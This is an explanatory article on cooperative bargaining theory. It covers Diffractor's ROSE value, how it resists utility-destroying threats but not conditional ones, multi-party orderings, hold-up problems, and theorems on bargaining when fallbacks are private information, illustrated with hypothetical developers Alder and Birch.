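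Under the coco value, the payment would be 160 and the payoffs 440 and 240. Both solutions leave each vendor better off than competing at the beach, but they divide the gain of 280 very differently. Under the ROSE value, the $1 vendor gains only 20, because moving to the airport costs it only 20 and it can extract little from the other vendor when it moves first. Removing the reward for threats therefore does not by itself favour the weaker party.

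### Taking turns at going first

Diffractor derives the formula from *initiative games*, versions of the original game in which one party moves first and the other replies in its own interest.

Suppose the $3 vendor has the initiative. It commits to the beach and pays the other vendor just enough to go to the airport, keeping 580 for itself. In this example, this outcome already achieves the joint maximum, so the $1 vendor gets the remaining 100.

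If the $1 vendor has the initiative, it commits to the beach. The $3 vendor would earn 300 there and only 240 at the airport, so the $1 vendor pays it 60 to go to the airport and keeps 140 of its own 200. The joint total is then 440, well short of the 680 they would earn under the best plan. The $3 vendor then counters by offering to switch to that plan, guaranteeing the $1 vendor the same 140 plus a cent and keeping the other 540. The party that goes first therefore gets the most surplus it can extract, and the other party gets the rest.

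The ROSE (*Random-Order Surplus Extraction*) value is the average of what each vendor gets over both orders. The $3 vendor gets 580 or 540, which averages to 560, and the $1 vendor gets 100 or 140, which averages to 120.

The order matters because refusing threats is hard to define when both parties claim to have moved first. In Chicken, each driver can announce that they will go straight and dismiss the other's announcement as a threat, and then they crash. Once it is clear who leads and who responds, both have an obvious best course. Picking the leader at random keeps the solution from favouring either party.

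Diffractor deliberately bases the ROSE value on the lowest level of strategy, where one party moves first and the other simply responds with whatever is best for itself. A cleverer responder would choose a policy for how to respond, to influence the first party's move. The first party could then choose a policy for responding to policies, and so on without end. At the higher levels, both parties tend towards the same policy of hurting the other as much as possible unless it gives in.

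Much of the protection from threats comes from this assumption. If Birch has already bound its agent to commit sabotage whenever Alder fails to pay 97.5, the agent isn't responding in Birch's interest, and the ROSE value cannot stop the agent. The ROSE value offers Alder a policy to follow towards every opponent. If Birch expects Alder to pay no more than 20 whatever Birch threatens, Birch gains nothing by binding its agent. One reader therefore described the ROSE value as a proposed norm for agents who want to avoid giving each other bad incentives.

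A further restriction is that the party that moves second may know the probabilities with which the first party chooses its moves, but not the move that comes up. Alex Mennen supplied a game that shows why this is needed. Two players, A and B, each call heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the calls match and loses 1 if they don't, but A may also pass and win 0.5 for certain. B can limit its expected loss to 0.5 by calling at random. If whoever moves second could see the actual call, A would win 0.5 when moving first and 1 when moving second. Averaged over the two orders, B would lose 0.75, more than it has to.

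The same payoffs also follow from a disagreement point. This version builds on a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for dealing with an opponent who has a different idea of fairness. Suppose someone offers you 40 of 100, keeping 60, when you think 50 is fair. You accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The other person then expects slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by being greedy, but most deals still go through. Each hot-dog vendor could use a similar method to stop the other from getting more than it would without the initiative. The limits would be 540 for the $3 vendor and 100 for the $1 vendor, which together fall 40 short of 680. Splitting that 40 equally gives 560 and 120.

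### Why a button that destroys utility changes nothing

Suppose the $1 vendor gets a button that destroys $1,000 of the $3 vendor's profit and costs nothing to press. Under the coco value, the button would raise the $1 vendor's payoff from 240 to 740 and reduce the $3 vendor's from 440 to −60.

Under the ROSE value, the $1 vendor could move first, go to the beach and press the button. The $3 vendor would then get −760 at the airport or −700 at the beach. The button lowers its best selfish payoff by 1,000, but it also lowers the largest joint total by 1,000, from 440 to −560. The extractable surplus is therefore still −560 − (−700) = 140. The $3 vendor would accept a worse deal, but there is less to take, and the two effects cancel.

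The button doesn't help when the $1 vendor replies either. Pressing it earns the vendor nothing, so the vendor's best selfish reply is worth the same as before. The reply with the largest joint total doesn't involve pressing it. Neither surplus changes, so the payoffs stay at 560 and 120.

Diffractor's theorem generalizes this to any number of parties. It modifies an arbitrary game so that each party, alongside its ordinary moves, chooses how much utility to destroy for every party, itself included, from zero up to a fixed limit. A party loses nothing by destroying another's utility, and the target loses the chosen amount whatever it does. Under the theorem, every party's ROSE value is the same in the new game as in the original. Diffractor adds that the limits can be any finite size and can differ between parties, so one party may be able to destroy a great deal and another little or nothing.

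The sabotage in the Alder and Birch example isn't quite a button of this kind, because it leaves Birch 5 worse off than acting alone. It is still harmless, because when only Birch can act, an option that neither gives Birch more than its best alternative nor increases the joint maximum has no effect on the ROSE value. The theorem does not cover a weapon that does damage only when the other side replies in a way its owner dislikes, and such *conditional threats* can still benefit the side that makes them.

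### Which other properties hold

The ROSE value is efficient and continuous, and redundant actions do not affect it. Diffractor proved a strong form of continuity. If no payoff in the game changes by more than some small amount, no party's ROSE value changes by more than a fixed multiple of that amount.

Every party also gets at least its maximin payoff. For two parties, this follows from the initiative games. A party that moves first can choose the move that guarantees its maximin payoff, and it pays the other party for a different reply only if it still gains after the payment. A party that moves second gets at least what its own best reply would earn, which is never less than its maximin payoff. The average of the two results is therefore at least the maximin payoff too.

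However, extra actions can hurt a party when both sides can act. Suppose Alder can also surrender its business, which leaves Alder with −17.5 and Birch with 117.5, whatever Birch does. This is the extra action in Kalai and Kalai's proof, without the shift in payoffs. If Alder has the initiative, it still gets 60. But if Birch has it, Birch can now choose sabotage, and Alder's best reply is to surrender. Alder's ROSE value falls to the average of 60 and −17.5, which is 21.25.

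This is why the coco proof fails for the ROSE value. It also shows how much the protection depends on what Alder can do in reply. Extra actions are certain not to harm a party only if that party has the initiative.

A more surprising proven property is that no party's ROSE value exceeds the most it could have earned in the original game without payments. So a party that can do a lot for others but little for itself, like the baker, receives little. Diffractor was unsure what to make of this. The property also blocks the general argument meant to show that every game without transferable utility has a corresponding solution, so that question remains open.

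When both sides can act, the evidence that the ROSE value is the right solution is weaker than in the one-sided case. Diffractor later proved uniqueness for two active parties by copying the earlier proof, but some of the axioms were not obvious enough to be satisfying. There is also no proof that a party that does better than the other in every outcome always gets the larger payoff, although Diffractor expects this to hold for two parties.

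Going beyond two parties required a different method. Diffractor first tried the *Shapley value*, which adds the parties to a coalition in random order and gives each one its average contribution. This was ruled out by an example in which the residents of a shared house live with a bomb that counts as a party. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so it would accept $1 not to explode. Almost any coalition it joins takes on that loss of 1, which gives the bomb a value just above −1. It therefore explodes, since that gets it 0. The final version ranks all the individuals in a random order of initiative and lets each extract surplus from those after it, which guarantees every party its maximin payoff.

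### Pure bargaining problems

In a pure bargaining problem, neither party can do anything alone. They either agree on one of the available outcomes or both get their fallbacks. For these problems, the ROSE approach selects *ROSE points* on the Pareto frontier.

A point on the frontier is a ROSE point if both parties fall short of their largest possible demands by the same amount, measured in an imaginary shared currency. A party's largest possible demand is the most it could ask for without pushing the other below its fallback. The slope of the frontier at the point gives the exchange rate between the parties' utilities, which is used to convert them into the shared currency. Some problems have more than one ROSE point.

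For Alder and Birch the currency is dollars. With fallbacks of 10 and 40, Alder could demand at most 60 and Birch at most 90. The ROSE point gives them 35 and 65, each 25 below the maximum. This is the equal split again. The split in the original game is 60 and 40 because Birch can only choose among three actions, while Alder decides what to pay. In a pure bargaining problem, Birch can also insist on a price. Similarly, Diffractor would set a price of $9 between a seller who values an object at $5 and a buyer who values it at $13, although the baker gets a cent. Two developers who both accept the ROSE approach could still disagree over whether their talks are more like the original game or a pure bargaining problem.

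In many pure bargaining problems, the disagreement point has no effect on the ROSE points. It matters only when it limits what one party can demand before the other would rather walk away. Suppose Alder and Birch have only the project's 100 to divide, and no agreement can give either of them less than 0. Birch has bound its agent to sabotage if there is no deal, so the fallbacks are −100 for Alder and 35 for Birch. Alder could demand at most 65, since Birch would get 35 without a deal. Birch could demand all 100, since even that would leave Alder better off than sabotage. The ROSE point is 32.5 for Alder and 67.5 for Birch, which is 2.5 more than Birch would get without the threat.

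The Nash solution with these fallbacks already gives Birch the full 100, so the outcome would not change if sabotage left Alder at −1,000.

This result depends on the limit on payments. If Alder could borrow without limit, every fall in its fallback would increase the amount Birch could demand. With unlimited payments and fallbacks of −100 for Alder and 35 for Birch, the ROSE point would give Alder −17.5 and Birch 117.5, the same as the coco value. ROSE points therefore don't resist threats if the parties accept a threat as the true fallback and nothing else limits what the victim can pay.

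*Random Extensive Form Games and its Application to Bargaining* (2015) defines a bargaining solution with no disagreement point. The solution is the outcome that rational players are very likely to come close to in a large, randomly generated sequential game. It is efficient and treats equally placed parties equally. But it depends only on the set of possible agreements, so it cannot protect a party with a good fallback unless someone first removes the agreements that party would refuse.

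### Better than tossing a coin

A simple way to settle a dispute is to toss a coin and let the winner choose its favourite outcome, as long as the loser would not rather walk away. The parties' expected payoffs from this procedure are called the *random-dictator point*. The toss itself gives neither party a reason to lie about which outcome it likes best.

Every ROSE point is at least as good for both parties as this coin toss. Suppose the parties are at a ROSE point and Alder considers a toss instead. If Alder wins, it moves up to its largest possible demand. If Birch wins, Birch gains as much in the imaginary currency as Alder would have gained by winning, by the definition of a ROSE point. No available outcome has a larger total in that currency than the ROSE point, so Alder must lose at least as much as Birch gains. Alder therefore stands to lose at least as much from the toss as it could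 gain, and the same reasoning applies to Birch.

When the parties are dividing money, the ROSE point and the coin toss give the same expected payoffs, but the ROSE point can be better when a compromise is available. Suppose two laboratories that cannot pay each other must agree on a release schedule, and each has a favourite schedule worth 10 to itself and 0 to the other. If a compromise schedule is worth 8 to each, the ROSE point is that compromise, while a coin toss between the favourites gives each an expected 5.

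This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that negotiators should reject any agreement that leaves either side worse off than the coin toss. The guarantee applies only to pure bargaining problems. In the original Alder and Birch game, Birch gets 40, less than the 65 it could expect from tossing a coin over the possible divisions.

Diffractor claims that the Nash solution does not always pass the same test. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, appears to contradict this by reporting that both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are at least as good for everyone as randomized dictatorship, but the two claims rest on different tests. The usual test is *midpoint domination*, which Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, define as giving each of *n* parties at least one *n*th of its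 ideal payoff. With two parties and fallbacks set to zero, each must get at least half its ideal payoff, which is its average payoff from a coin toss that leaves the loser with only its fallback.

In the sabotage example with 100 to divide, this test requires Alder to get at least −17.5, halfway between its fallback of −100 and its largest possible demand of 65. The Nash solution gives Alder 0, so it passes. But an actual coin toss would leave Alder with 0 if it lost and 65 if it won, an average of 32.5, and the Nash solution fails that stricter test. The difference between the tests matters most when a threat has made the fallback much worse than anything the parties would agree to.

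### Forum research and its academic neighbours

Diffractor presented the ROSE value as original research and was unsure whether it was the final answer. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version. Readers can check the two-party results by hand, as in the examples above, but the claims about many parties and about games without payments rest on longer proofs.

There has been little later work on the ROSE value. Diffractor mentioned a stronger candidate in a comment, though much about it still needed checking, and went on to write mainly about decision theory. The LessWrong post *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) suggested two variants. One would average over longer sequences of moves in which a party can act more than once. In the other, a fixed share of every payment would be lost in transit. Neither variant has a worked-out theory, and the post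 has no answers.

Parts of the idea closely resemble work in the academic literature. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, count midpoint domination among five "classical and uncontroversial" axioms. The only solution satisfying all five gives each of *n* parties 1/*n* of its ideal payoff, then divides what remains equally. For two parties dividing money, this again gives the equal split. Like ROSE points, the solution starts from the most each party could demand. However, it is a solution for pure bargaining problems and lacks the initiative games that protect a party from an opponent's other moves.

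Every result proved about the ROSE value assumes that both parties know all the payoffs. Diffractor left open whether the ROSE value extends to games with private information, as Kalai and Kalai showed the coco value does in some cases.

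## Threats and disputes that the ROSE value does not settle

A button that destroys utility does not change the ROSE value, because it does the same damage whatever the victim does next. An agent can still benefit from a weapon whose damage depends on how the victim responds.

### A threat that spares cooperation

Suppose Alder gains control of the data centre that Birch uses. Alder can now arrange for Birch to lose access unless it cooperates. Cooperation still gives Alder 80 and Birch 20. If Birch acts alone or commits sabotage, the lockout leaves Birch with 10 and doesn't change what Alder gets. This is a conditional threat, because it lowers Birch's payoff only for the replies that Alder dislikes.

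If Alder has the initiative, it sets up the lockout first. Birch's best reply is then to cooperate for 20. The joint total is still 100, so Alder's extractable surplus rises from 60 to 80. Birch's surplus stays at 40, because Alder has nothing to gain from a lockout once Birch has moved. The ROSE formula gives Alder 50 + ½ × (80 − 40) = 70 and Birch 30. Alder now pays Birch 10 instead of 20, and no lockout occurs.

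The table shows the effect of harsher and milder lockouts, with Alder's payoff first.

| Birch's payoff under a lockout | ROSE value | Coco value |
|---|---|---|
| No lockout possible | 60, 40 | −17.5, 117.5 |
| 30 | 65, 35 | −15, 115 |
| 10 | 70, 30 | −5, 105 |
| −100 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| −1,000 | 70, 30 | 80, 20 |

Under the ROSE value, Alder gains nothing from making the lockout harsher once cooperation is Birch's best reply. Under the coco value, Alder's payoff keeps rising until the lockout would leave Birch at −160. Conditional threats therefore still benefit the threatener under the ROSE value, but the benefit is proportional to what the threatener can win rather than to the harm it could do.

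The limit comes from the fact that no party's ROSE value exceeds the most that party could earn without payments. This property had puzzled Diffractor, who came to see it as a cap on what a party can lose to conditional threats.

Both sides may arm themselves in this way. Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog vendors could each threaten to ruin the other's profits unless the other went to the airport. The $3 vendor would then get 600 when moving first, up from 580, and the $1 vendor would get 200, up from 140. The ROSE values would change from 560 and 120 to 540 and 140. Whichever vendor moves first would get its best possible day, and the other would get the rest of the joint maximum. Diffractor notes that this is close to tossing a coin to decide who wins outright.

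The cap is much weaker if a threat can depend on the payment itself. Suppose Birch installs a device that cooperates if Alder has paid slightly less than 180 and commits sabotage otherwise. If Birch has the initiative, it switches the device on, and Alder's best reply is to pay, which leaves Alder at about −100. If Alder has the initiative, it still gets 60. Alder's average is therefore −20, slightly worse than its −17.5 under the coco value, because Birch can now gain as much as it can destroy. Agents that can make verifiable commitments might well build such a device, so they would have to agree on whether it counts as one of Birch's moves.

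Diffractor left open whether some variant of the ROSE value could handle conditional threats better. In a later comment, Diffractor announced one candidate, found it was still vulnerable, and then claimed that another "provably evades" the problem but needed a lot more work. Diffractor does not seem to have published the proof or the solution.

### Choosing between several ROSE points

Parties who cannot pay each other may face a different problem, because they can have more than one ROSE point. In the example of the two laboratories, each had a favourite release schedule worth 10 to itself and 0 to the other, and the compromise worth 8 to each was a ROSE point. If the laboratories can also settle by lottery, there are two more ROSE points.

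One ROSE point is a lottery that selects the second laboratory's favourite with a probability of 37.5 percent and the compromise otherwise. The first laboratory expects 5 and the second 8.75. On this part of the frontier, the second laboratory gives up 1 for every 4 that the first gains. The first laboratory's shortfall of 5 therefore counts the same as the second's shortfall of 1.25, as the definition requires. The third ROSE point reverses these payoffs, giving the first laboratory 8.75 and the second 5. Two laboratories that accept the ROSE approach could still disagree about which of the three points to choose.

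Diffractor suggests treating this choice as another bargaining problem and applying the ROSE approach again. Suppose the laboratories agree that neither should get less than its worst ROSE point, which is 5. If 5 becomes each laboratory's new fallback, its worst ROSE point rises to 6.875. A third round raises this to about 7.58 and a fourth to about 7.84. Each round removes five-eighths of the remaining distance to the compromise at 8, so stopping after a few rounds would lose very little.

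Diffractor has not proved that the process works this well in general, and isn't sure what the fallbacks in each round should be. John Harsanyi had a similar idea for games without payments that have several coco solutions. A reader commenting on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggested bargaining repeatedly over fallbacks until another round would take more computation than the possible gain is worth. At that point, a party would gladly let the other side decide or settle the matter with a coin flip.

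Another commenter objected that repeated bargaining only moves the dispute to a higher level, because one stubborn party could threaten to destroy everything unless it got its favourite ROSE point. Diffractor replied that if talks fail in the third round, the parties still get that round's fallbacks, which are 6.875 each in the example. But this helps only if the stubborn party honours what it agreed to in earlier rounds.

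Diffractor conceded that an opponent can always be stubborn, and wanted only to ensure that the opponent doesn't gain from it. Diffractor again used a method of Yudkowsky's, in which each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and makes a series of concessions that also leave the other side slightly worse off. A side might start at 100 each, then offer 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. An opponent who holds out for more concessions ends up with less. The commenter asked how this would stop a stubborn party in a game that nobody can leave, and the discussion ended without anyone demonstrating that it would.

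DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"* why even agents that can make conditional commitments may insist on incompatible demands. Suppose the first laboratory waits to see which ROSE point its rival's agent will demand, and then accepts it. This avoids conflict, but the rival can instruct its agent to demand more from anyone who looks first. An agent that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash has the same weakness. Either laboratory may therefore prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict, though DiGiovanni does not claim that conflict is inevitable. The two agents might still coordinate if they reasoned alike, but a shared decision theory doesn't guarantee that they have the same model of the situation or the same evidence.

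A stubborn party may also refuse to join a concession procedure. DiGiovanni's earlier *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* imagines an AI called Clippy that is confident its opponent, Friendly, will back down. If Clippy agreed to Yudkowsky's procedure, Friendly would know that incompatible demands could no longer lead to the worst conflict, and might demand more. Clippy therefore refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

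Repeated bargaining over ROSE points seems vulnerable to the same reasoning. The more it reduces the losses from disagreement, the less reason a laboratory has to moderate its first demand. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* pursues one alternative, which is to make conflict less harmful without requiring the parties to agree first on what is fair.

### Three or more developers

Diffractor first tried to include more parties by treating each possible group as one large party bargaining with everyone else, then using the Shapley value to divide the results. This goes wrong in the example of the bomb in the shared house. Suppose two residents each value the intact house at 10. The bomb loses 1 by not exploding, so the most that all three can get together is 19.

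The first resident alone can extract 10, because the second resident and the bomb would get 9 between them if they acted in their own interest. If the bomb joins the first resident, the two can extract only 9, because the second resident alone would get 10. The bomb lowers its new team's total by 1 because the team must compensate it for not exploding. It adds nothing if it joins first or last, so its average contribution over the three positions is −⅓. But it can guarantee itself 0 by exploding. With nine residents, its average contribution would be −0.8.

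The random-order definition avoids this by letting each individual extract surplus for itself instead of for a team. The last party in the ranking replies in its own interest. The party before it anticipates this and pays for a better reply if that is worth it, and so on back to the first. Each party then gets whatever it adds to the total that those ranked before it could extract. In all six orders, one of the residents pays the bomb 1. The bomb ends with 0 and doesn't explode, and the residents get 9.5 each on average.

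For developers, the ranking determines who pays for cooperation. Suppose a third company, Cedar, would gain 20 if Birch cooperated with Alder and nothing otherwise. Cedar, like Alder, can only pay. The joint maximum is now 120, and Birch gets 40 in every order. Alder makes the payment of 20 that Birch needs in three of the six orders, and Cedar makes it in the other three. On average, Alder gets 70, Birch 40 and Cedar 10, so Cedar cannot leave the whole payment to Alder.

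The calculation grows quickly with more developers. Five developers have 120 orders, each with its own chain of payments to work out, and Diffractor knew of no efficient method even for a single order. Sampling orders would help only if each one were easy to compute. It is also unclear how ROSE points work for more than two parties, and whether they would still be at least as good for everyone as choosing a dictator at random.

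### Investing before the talks

The honest baker, who can expect only a cent for bread that is already baked, has what economists call a *hold-up problem*. A party that has spent money on a deal cannot recover it by walking away, so the other side has no need to repay it.

Birch would face this problem if it had to spend 15 adapting its systems before it could cooperate. Once Birch had spent the money, the ROSE value would still give it 40, or 25 after the expense, so Birch would do better to act alone. The companies would then get 50 between them instead of 85. An equal split would give Birch 65, or 50 after the expense, so Birch would make the investment.

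The reply to the baker objection was that the parties should agree on the price beforehand. If Alder and Birch negotiate before Birch spends anything, the ROSE value counts the 15 it will spend as part of the cost of cooperating. Alder then pays 35 instead of 20, which leaves Birch with 40 and Alder with 45. If the adaptation had only an even chance of working, Alder could promise to pay 50 if it worked and nothing if it didn't, which would again give Birch 40 on average.

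Birch is then willing to invest but makes no profit from it. The agreement must also be binding, since Alder would gain by reopening it once Birch had spent the money. Such an agreement is harder to write when Alder doesn't yet know how much it will value the project. As with the baker's customer, the average payment has to cover the cost, but whichever case arises, Alder would prefer an agreement that charged it less in that case and more in the others.

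Competition between buyers may not help a seller. Suppose one customer values the loaf at $8 and another at $3. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a prediction that, when everyone is patient, the price will approach half the higher value or all of the lower value, whichever is greater, which here is $4. The prediction holds in one kind of equilibrium, but other kinds allow any price from $4 to $8.

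Under the ROSE value, a baker who bargains with both customers together still gets nothing, because every outcome without payments is worth nothing to the baker. Averaged over the six orderings of the three players, the keener customer pays the other $1.50 to give way. But if the second customer has already made a binding offer of $3, the baker has a fallback of $3 and gets $3. A developer whose work is useful to several rivals would therefore want a firm offer from one of them before it negotiates with the others.

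Birch would also have a reason to invest in work that is useful without a partner. Suppose it could spend 15 before the talks to raise the value of acting alone from 40 to 56. The ROSE value would then give Birch 56, or 41 after the expense. That is more than the 40 it would get without investing, so it would spend the money. Alder's payoff would fall from 60 to 44, although the joint project still brings in 100 and Birch never acts alone.

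## Why a hidden fallback cannot both count and leave the bargain efficient

In the version of the example with a hidden fallback, the companies have 100 to divide if they cooperate, but only Birch knows whether it could earn 40 or 70 alone. Alder considers both equally likely.

### Alder's final offer

Suppose Alder can make one final offer, which Birch must accept or refuse. If Alder offers a payment that brings Birch's total to 70, Birch accepts whatever its type and Alder keeps 30. If Alder offers a payment that brings Birch's total to 40, a type-40 Birch accepts and Alder keeps 60, but a type-70 Birch refuses and Alder gets its fallback of 10. The lower offer gives Alder 35 on average, 5 more than the 30 it keeps by offering 70.

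On average, an offer that fails half the time gives Alder 5 more than the safe offer would and Birch 15 less. Each failure wastes 20.

If *p* is the probability that Birch is type 40, the low offer gives Alder 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 50*p*, which is more than 30 whenever *p* is above 40 percent. A more elaborate scheme wouldn't help. Alder could make a deal with some probability *q* when Birch claims to be type 70, but it would have to give a type-40 Birch enough to stop it from making the same claim. At even odds, Alder's average would be 35 − 5*q*, so its best choice is to always refuse a deal when Birch claims to be type 70.

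A better fallback for the weaker type can raise the companies' expected total. If acting alone were worth 55 or 70 to Birch, a low offer of 55 would give Alder only 27.5 on average, so Alder would make the safe offer and the expected total would rise from 90 to 100. Manea and Maskin (2020) describe the same effect with a seller and a buyer who values the goods at either 3 or 7. The seller charges 7 and trades half the time. If the higher value falls to 5, the seller charges 3 and always trades. The expected total gain rises from 3.5 to 4, even though the buyer values the goods less on average.

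Alder could ask Birch for its fallback before making the offer, but both types would answer "70". In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses this problem to explain why states fight. War is costly, so both sides would be better off agreeing to its outcome without fighting. In Fearon's model, one state chooses how much to take, and the other either accepts this or goes to war. If the first state doesn't know how costly the other would find a war, and its own costs are not too large, its best choice carries some risk of war. Alder's gamble similarly depends on its own fallback. If that were below 0 instead of 10, Alder would make the safe offer.

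Fearon then lets the second state announce what it would fight for. If the announcement costs nothing, the second state will say whatever minimizes its loss, so the first state learns nothing and the risk of war stays the same. (The proof leaves out cases where the first state picks its demand at random.) Germany's leaders in 1914 therefore had little to gain from asking Britain and Russia whether they would fight. A costly signal, such as mobilizing troops or signing an alliance, can reveal more.

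In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, Alder's low offer can lead to a deal or a failure, depending on something Alder could not have known.

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states cannot commit to keeping an agreement. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligent AI.

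### When no deal may be the right outcome

Alder always has a safe offer available, but there may be none in the setting of the best-known theorem about bargaining with private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller with a single object and a potential buyer. Each knows only its own valuation of the object. The valuations are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. Trade is efficient only when the buyer's valuation is higher.

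Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no mechanism can be incentive compatible, individually rational and always efficient unless an outsider subsidizes it. If the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the subsidy must be at least 1/6, which equals the expected gains from trade. Without a subsidy, the best they can do is trade only when the buyer values the object at least 1/4 more than the seller does. They can achieve this with a simple game in which each side names a price and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. This captures about 84 percent of the possible gains.

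The theorem depends on how valuations are distributed. Suppose the seller values the object at either 1 or 4 and the buyer at either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is efficient, because only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 can gain from trade, and both would accept that price. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if wealth affects their choices enough.

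*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes the theorem as applying "when gains from trade are uncertain". For Alder and Birch, only the size of the gain is uncertain. Both know that they ought to agree, and a fixed total of 70 for Birch ensures that they do, but it gives both types of Birch the same amount.

### The theorem on hidden fallbacks

The economists Eric van Damme and Xu Lang asked whether any efficient mechanism could do better than this and give a party with a stronger fallback a larger share. In van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, the answer is no if four conditions hold:

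- The fallbacks are the only private information.
- Both parties know that some agreement would be better for both of them than no deal.
- The Pareto frontier is a straight line, as it is when the parties can pay each other freely.
- Every combination of the two parties' types is possible.

Under these conditions, an efficient, incentive-compatible mechanism must give every type of a given party the same expected payoff, whatever the size of its fallback.

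If talks between Alder and Birch never fail, Birch never receives its fallback, so both types of Birch care only about the total they get from the deal. If claiming "70" brought a larger total than claiming "40", both types would claim "70". Birch must therefore expect the same total whatever its type. A type-70 Birch won't take less than 70, and Alder won't accept less than 10, so that total lies between 70 and 90. A type-40 Birch then gains at least 30 because Alder cannot see its fallback.

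Birch's payoff can depend on its type only if talks sometimes fail. A type-40 Birch that claims to be type 70 gets the same payoff as a real type 70 if there is a deal and 30 less if there isn't. The two types' payoffs can therefore differ by at most 30 times the probability that talks fail after a claim of 70, and not at all if that probability is zero.

The ROSE value gives a type-40 Birch 40 and a type-70 Birch 70, so no efficient mechanism can deliver it here. The result also qualifies the advice in the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* that a better fallback gives a bargainer more power. Van Damme and Lang call this advice incomplete because the outcome may not depend on a fallback that the other side can't see. They add that their model takes the fallbacks as given, so it can't directly test advice about improving them.

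### When both fallbacks are hidden

The result is less obvious when both sides have private information and one side's fallback is a clue to the other's. Suppose Alder's fallback is either 10 or 20 and Birch's is either 40 or 70. The companies compete for the same customers, so usually only one of them is strong, meaning that it has its better fallback. Only Alder is strong 40 percent of the time, only Birch 40 percent, both 10 percent, and neither 10 percent. A weak Alder therefore has good reason to believe Birch when it claims to be strong.

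Suppose the agents try a mechanism that gives Birch 80 if only Birch claims to be strong, 60 if only Alder does, and 70 if neither does. Alder gets the rest of the 100. The agents still have to decide what happens if both claim to be strong.

A weak Birch usually faces a strong Alder. To deter Birch from exaggerating, the mechanism must give it no more than 57.5 when both companies claim strength. A weak Alder usually faces a strong Birch and is also tempted to exaggerate. To deter Alder, the mechanism must give it at most 17.5 in the same case, so Birch must get at least 82.5 if the full 100 is divided. The mechanism can meet both limits only by wasting some of the 100, because otherwise whatever it takes from one company goes to the other.

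Van Damme and Lang's proof generalizes this conflict. It treats the mechanism as a game in which each party's move is the type it reports.

1. An efficient mechanism always divides the full 100, so the game is *constant-sum*, meaning that one party can gain only what the other loses. The parties never receive their fallbacks, so these don't affect the payoffs in the game. A party's type matters only as a clue to what the other will report.

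2. Imagine that a mediator draws a pair of types from the common prior and privately tells each party which type to report. Incentive compatibility means that neither party can gain by ignoring this recommendation, which makes honest reporting a correlated equilibrium of the game.

3. In a constant-sum game, each party has a strategy that guarantees it a certain amount on average, called its *value*, and the two values add up to 100. A party can use this strategy whatever the mediator recommends, so no type can expect less than the value.

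4. If some type expected more than the value, that party's average over all its types would be above the value too. The other party's average would then be below its own value, even though it can guarantee that amount. This is impossible, so every type expects exactly the value.

The first step uses the requirement that every combination of types be possible, because efficiency requires a mechanism to divide the full 100 only when the combination of reports could be true.

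The theorem concerns each type's expected payoff, so the payoffs could still vary from one pair of reports to another. Van Damme and Lang show that this variation also disappears if no type's beliefs about the other party are a weighted combination of the beliefs of its own party's other types. This condition usually holds when both parties have the same number of types. It holds in the example above, so an efficient mechanism there would have to give Birch the same total after every pair of reports.

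An efficient mechanism cannot use information about hidden fallbacks, so the agents might as well agree on a fixed deal or lottery without reporting anything. This is an advantage for developers that would rather keep their fallbacks secret.

### Coin tosses and equal gains

If the situation is also symmetric, only one solution remains. Suppose two people must decide who gets a dollar they cannot split, and each gets 25 cents if they don't agree. Each knows their own attitude to risk but not the other's. If both attitudes were known to both people, the standard bargaining solutions would give the more cautious person a better chance of the dollar, because a sure 25 cents is worth more to someone who dislikes gambling.

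When attitudes are hidden, this is no longer possible. As long as both parties are known to prefer a fair coin toss to 25 cents, any efficient mechanism that treats them alike must give each the same expected payoff as the toss. Van Damme and Lang prove that, in every symmetric problem that meets their conditions, the result is equivalent to a 50/50 lottery over the two parties' favourite outcomes.

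Equal gains are much harder to achieve. Van Damme and Lang consider mechanisms in which every type of each party expects the same gain over its fallback. A type-70 Birch would then have to get 30 more than a type-40 Birch, which is possible only if talks fail every time Birch claims to be type 70.

Deals with a type-40 Birch are still possible. They produce a gain of 50 half the time, or 25 on average, so each company can expect to gain 12.5. A type-40 Birch ends with 52.5 and a type-70 Birch with 82.5, but Alder has to pay the type-70 Birch its 12.5 gain even though they make no deal. If Alder could pay only out of the project's earnings, a type-70 Birch would gain nothing. Equality would then require that nobody gain anything, and the companies would never cooperate.

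When both fallbacks are hidden and independent, an equal-gains mechanism can produce a deal only if both parties have their lowest possible fallbacks. If each party had ten equally likely possible fallbacks, at least 99 in 100 negotiations would end without a deal. With full information, the same idea of fairness always gives an efficient result.

### Where the result does not hold

A mechanism can make a fallback count if the parties tolerate some waste. Suppose Alder and Birch split the gain equally whenever they make a deal, but call off the talks 37.5 percent of the time when Birch claims to be type 70. A type-40 Birch gets 65 by telling the truth. If it lies, it gets 80 with probability 62.5 percent and 40 otherwise, which also averages 65. A type-70 Birch gets 76.25 on average, and the expected waste is only 3.75.

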